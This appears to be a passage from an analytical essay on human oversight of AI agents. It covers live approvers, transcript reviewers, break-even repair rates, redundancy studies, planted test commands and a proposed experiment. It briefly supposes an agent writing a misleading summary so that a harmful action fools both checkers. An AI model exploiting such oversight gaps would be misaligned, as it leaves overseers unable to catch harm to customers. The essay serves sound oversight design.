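| The engineer | Harm she lets through | Remains after 80% repair | Remains after 30% repair | Break-even repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| behaves as before | 15.6% | 3.1% | 10.9% | 0% |
| tolerates more risk | 41.9% | 8.4% | 29.3% | 63% |
| tolerates more risk and reads less closely | 76.6% | 15.3% | 53.6% | 80% |

In the last row, the reviewer repairs 80% of the damage, but the company ends up with almost the same amount of harm as before it hired him.

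A repair rate of 63% is hard to reach. If reading, flagging, recognition and reversal were equally likely to succeed, each would have to succeed about 89% of the time. The invented figures used earlier gave a repair rate of 18%.

These figures don't count the work that the engineer no longer delays. When she tolerates more risk, she halts 4% of harmless actions instead of 16%. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false stop, the break-even rate for total losses is only about a third. A retailer could therefore reasonably prefer the more tolerant engineer even though more harm gets through. But much of that harm falls on the retailer's customers, while the retailer gets the finished work.

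The danger in this example comes from overestimating the reviewer. If the engineer knows that the reviewer repairs 30% of the damage, and she reads as closely as ever, she lets through about 20% of harmful actions. About 14% of the harm remains after review, slightly less than if she worked alone.

### Whether the first checker eases off

Most of the evidence for loafing concerns partners who work at the same time, or second inspectors who see that the first rarely errs. A live overseer checks before the transcript reviewer does, and experiments on people who check first give less reason to worry about loafing.

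Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E among visual noise and similar-looking Fs. Some worked alone. Others believed they were the first or second of two inspectors, that neither would see the other's marks, and that only their joint result would count. The first inspectors covered as much of each image as people working alone and took about as long, even though these conditions make it easy to loaf. They found 4.5 of the nine targets in each block of images, compared with 3.6 for people alone, but the difference could be due to chance.

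In a second experiment, the first inspectors knew that their partner would see their marks. They spent 8.9 seconds on each image, compared with 7.6 for people working alone, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Cymek also describes earlier studies of chemical quality control and of ultrasound images of copper parts, where again first inspectors did no worse when they knew that somebody would check after them.

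This is the best evidence that adding a later check doesn't have to make the first person's work worse. But each group had only about 20 people, enough to detect a large effect but not a moderate one. The inspectors had no competing tasks, and nobody told them how many of their misses the partner would find. Tennis officials, who did change their standard, knew that Hawk-Eye was accurate and had more than a year to adjust to it.

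### Missing the same things

Two checkers who each find 70% of defects will together find 91% if their misses are unrelated. In Cymek's first experiment, people working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%. Within the pairs, the first inspectors found 50% and the second 46%, so the pairs' 71% was close to the roughly 73% expected if their misses were unrelated.

But the letters were in random places, while a harmful action may look harmless for a reason that affects every reader, such as a misleading summary written by the agent. Suppose one harmful action in ten fools both the engineer and the reviewer, while their average success rates stay the same. If the engineer behaves as before, the share of harm that remains rises from 3.1% to 10.6%. If she tolerates more risk, it rises from 8.4% to 13.5%, which is only slightly better than having no review.

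An employer could easily overlook this problem, because a reviewer tested on a random selection of harmful actions would still repair 80% of them. But a careful engineer has already stopped most of the recognisable ones, so the reviewer would repair only about a third of the harm that got past the engineer.

Checkers who work in different ways should miss fewer of the same problems. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes 22 incidents in one working agent system. People who looked at the output from a user's perspective caught about 70% of them, and tests caught almost none. The operators then built an automated observer that searches daily for the known kinds of failure. It recognised none of the four incidents held back to test it. A program like this can save people from rechecking for known failures, but it is a poor substitute for a person when the failure is new.

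### Finding the harm in time

The same incidents took between 13 hours and 60 days to detect. A reviewer who finds a bad deletion after 60 days may have no backup left to restore.

Suppose half of the harm is irreversible and review repairs 80% of the rest. The overall repair rate is then 40%, well below the break-even rate for an engineer who tolerates more risk. If she behaves as before, 9.4% of the harm remains, compared with 25% if she counts on 80% repair for every action.

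Repair can also fail because the tools for it don't work. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), which covers one operator's project, found the clearest failures of assurance in backups, audits, monitoring and automated recovery. The operator could see whether a visible feature worked, but had to rely on the software's own reports about the backups. An overseer who approves a deletion because a backup exists may be relying on one that nobody has ever tried to restore.

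### More guards and less security

A similar dispute arose over nuclear security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists Sagan's three reasons. A single fault can defeat all the guards at once, and each new recruit might be the insider who causes it. Guards may shirk because they expect others to act. Managers who feel safer may take on more dangerous work, which Sagan calls overcompensation.

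Overcompensation could undo the benefit of transcript review even if the live overseer never changes, because a company that feels protected may give its agent access to more systems. With the engineer who tolerates more risk, review that repairs 80% cuts the remaining harm from 15.6% to 8.4%. If the company then gives the agent work that produces nearly twice as many harmful actions, the total harm returns to about its original level.

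Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's conclusion depends on how much guards shirk, for which there were no public data. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards achieve nothing. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each added guard. The force's combined effectiveness is then much higher than in Sagan's model and never falls to zero. With a multiplier of 0.95, it soon approaches 100%.

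The two models' predictions differ much less for a second guard than for a sixth. If guards succeed or fail independently, two together are 84% effective on Sagan's assumption and 87% or 92% on Bunn's, compared with 75% for one guard. The pair would be better than one guard unless each guard's effectiveness fell to 50% or less. On Sagan's assumption, overall effectiveness starts to decline with the third guard, and five guards are worse than one. This decline matters more to a company that already has a live overseer, an AI monitor and a human reviewer and is considering an audit than to one adding its second check.

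Bunn also suggested that more guards might help each other. For example, a larger force can enforce a two-person rule, under which nobody is alone with something one traitor could use to cause a catastrophe. Later review offers a weaker version of this protection, but it can still expose an overseer who approves harm on purpose.

Simulation has not settled the dispute. In Ghaffarzadegan's model, shirking alone wasted effort but did not make the site less secure, while the risk of insiders did. But the model assumes that a guard's effectiveness never drops below 55%, which rules out the collapse Sagan described. In a panel discussion published by CISAC (2017), a Stanford research centre, Sagan said his exchange with Bunn had been theoretical and had shown them how little good empirical work existed on insider threats.

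### Telling overseers what review cannot repair

An overseer who knows which actions are irreversible has no reason to be lenient about them. Suppose half of the harm is irreversible. If the engineer keeps her old standard for that half and tolerates more risk only for the rest, 12% of the harm remains, compared with 25% when she counts on repair for everything. If she is told only that review repairs 40% of the harm on average, 13.5% remains, and she also halts slightly more of the harmless actions.

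This is a calculation that nobody seems to have tested on overseers. Some developers said they paid less attention when an agent worked in a sandbox, and the engineer could likewise read requests less closely once she learns that they are reversible. If she does, 15.5% of the harm remains, which eliminates the benefit of review.

The information takes little effort to give but more to keep accurate, because somebody has to practise restoring the data and time how long detection takes. The company should also say who settles which cases. Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight template to a hiring system and, by writing down the roles, found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

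### Reviewing approvals and refusals at random

A company short of reviewers might have them read only what the live overseer flags. In the worked example, this makes things worse, because the engineer now flags doubtful actions and lets them run, when without review she would have refused them. If the reviewer repairs 80% of the damage from the flagged actions and never sees the others, about 21% of the harm remains.

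If the reviewer checked random samples of both the live overseer's approvals and her refusals, he would have some chance of catching any kind of error she makes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a similar check on automated monitors, in which people judge flagged cases to estimate false alarms and a sample of unflagged cases to estimate misses.

The reviewer needs to sample far fewer refusals than approvals to judge the engineer's accuracy. Of 10,000 actions, the attentive engineer refuses about 1,750, of which nearly one in ten is harmful, so 200 refusals are enough to show how often she is right. She approves about 8,250, of which only 31 are harmful. A random sample of 500 approvals would contain about two of them, too few to estimate how often she approves harmful actions. The reviewer can do better by sampling risky-looking approvals more often and giving each one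 less weight in the estimate.

Reviewing a random sample of approvals is mainly a way to measure and grade the overseer's work. A reviewer who reads 5% of approvals can't repair more than about 5% of the harm, and the company should tell the overseer this.

### Hiding the live verdict from the reviewer

If a reviewer judges each request before he learns the engineer's answer, he can't mistake a deferred approval for her considered judgement. Mitchell and colleagues likewise advise people who receive an agent's recommendation to form their own view before they see it, so that it doesn't anchor them.

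The evidence that two checkers catch more when the second can't see the first's marks is weak. In Cymek's second experiment, second inspectors saw marks they believed their partner had made. They searched each image for 7.0 seconds, less than the first inspectors, and marked 0.4 false targets in 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people working alone. But when the marks stopped appearing in the last block, these pairs found 67% of the targets, nearly as many as the 70% found by blind pairs in that block. Cymek also cites a Dutch study of mammograms in which blind second readings found slightly more cancers and raised slightly more false alarms.

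Hiding the engineer's verdict from the reviewer takes work, because the agent's next step in the transcript shows whether she let it act. The company would have to cut the transcript off at the agent's request and reveal the rest only after the reviewer had recorded his own verdict. This would also protect the engineer from hindsight bias when he grades her. But it would slow repair, since he can't start restoring anything until he knows that the action went ahead. The company could therefore use blind review for the sample it grades and give other reviewers full transcripts to check for damage.

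### Planting test cases

Airports have long tested the people who watch for rare dangers. Many use threat image projection, software that adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners see more threats this way and learn how well they are doing. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require it. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many planted items to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work. At the airport the researchers studied, screeners found 88% of the planted items.

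Test cases lose their value if people can recognise them as tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 test images, and 34% of the images showed an unnatural-looking item or an implausible scene. The share was 65% when the threat was among loose items in a tray but only 8% when it was in a bag. A screener could learn to spot fakes instead of weapons. An engineer could likewise learn to spot planted commands if they were out of place, such as an order to wipe a database during a job on a web page's colours. Harmful actions taken from past transcripts and adapted to the current job would be harder to recognise. The software would also have to stop each planted action from doing damage if the engineer approved it.

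Planting also changes how overseers behave on real requests. If it doubled the share of harmful requests from 2% to 4%, and the engineer treated every request as real, her best threshold for stopping an action would fall. She would stop 91% of harmful actions instead of 84%, but also 26% of harmless ones instead of 16%. Measuring her hit rate to within about 10 percentage points would take fifty planted commands, which would take 2,500 requests to deliver at this rate of planting.

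Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test case should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that people may work to improve a measure of oversight rather than the oversight itself.

### Keeping live approval for irreversible actions

If nobody can undo an action, only the live overseer's decision can prevent the harm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises putting human checkpoints where intervention can still change the outcome. Mungan contrasts referees, whose errors later review can largely reverse, with soldiers who need an overseer's permission to fire. Advance approval also has a drawback, since the soldier may lose the chance to act while waiting.

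The most promising arrangement is to ask the overseer only about irreversible actions, where later review can't replace real-time attention. This would reduce requests to about 80 per 10,000 tool calls, since Claude classified 0.8% of nearly a million calls as irreversible. An overseer with so few decisions has more time for each, and Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands less often after they had answered 50 requests.

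But this arrangement depends on correctly sorting reversible actions from irreversible ones. Several harmless-looking steps can add up to permanent damage. An engineer who no longer sees the reversible steps may also lack the context to judge the irreversible ones, so the request to email 12,400 customers should come with the earlier query result that lists their recent orders. Some actions can be reversed only for a limited time, so a company that keeps backups for 30 days and can take 60 days to find a fault should treat deletions as permanent.

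### An experiment to isolate the effect

The three-group test proposed earlier (no review, repair only, grading only) can't show how repair and grading combine. Researchers would need to add a fourth group that expects both, and assign people to the groups at random. All four groups would oversee the same simulated agent and know that the software stores a complete transcript, but the no-review group would hear that nobody will read it. The colleague who only repairs would undo 80% of any damage without seeing who approved what. All participants would lose some pay for harm remaining at the end, so that they benefited from repair. Grades would weigh misses and false stops by the damage they do, so that refusing every action didn't earn a good grade.

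Researchers could estimate sensitivity, threshold and lapses with the graded requests and decoys described earlier, and add the third button for doubtful cases. If nobody reads the transcript, people would press this button just to express uncertainty, so their presses would give a baseline. Any presses above that baseline in the groups with repair would measure how often people leave the decision to the later review.

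Participants would see no repairs until the end, because immediate corrections would teach them about both the task and the reviewer. Researchers would also ask participants what share of the damage they had expected the reviewer to repair. Since participants would make all their decisions before any repair, researchers could calculate how much harm would remain if the reviewer repaired less than promised, and find the break-even rate for real people.

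An experiment needs about 256 harmful cases per group to detect a difference between hit rates of 84% and 74%, with 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so ten cases from one person carry less information than one case from each of ten people. If each person sees ten harmful cases and the within-person correlation is 0.1, the experiment needs 256 × (1 + 9 × 0.1) / 10, or about 49 people per group. If the correlation is 0.3, it needs about 95.

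Testing whether grading cancels the effect of repair requires more people, because researchers must compare two differences. If repair lowered hits by 10 points without grading and not at all with it, they would need about 98 people per group, or 392 altogether. If grading cancelled only half of the fall, they would need about four times as many. Sessions would also be long, because at a realistic 2% rate of harm it takes 500 requests to include ten harmful ones. Researchers might have to spread these over several days.

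A laboratory study may miss the effect. Bunn proposed using mock attacks to study how guard performance varies with the size of the force, but he noted that guards know when an exercise is under way and that social shirking is probably weakest then. Volunteers also know they are being studied, so finding no effect in them would be weaker evidence than finding one. A company could repeat the test on real shifts by drawing lots each evening to decide whether anyone will review that night's transcript, telling the engineer the result before she starts, and planting a few commands that are blocked before they run. Every night, reviewed or not, it would have to limit the agent to work that the company could accept losing.
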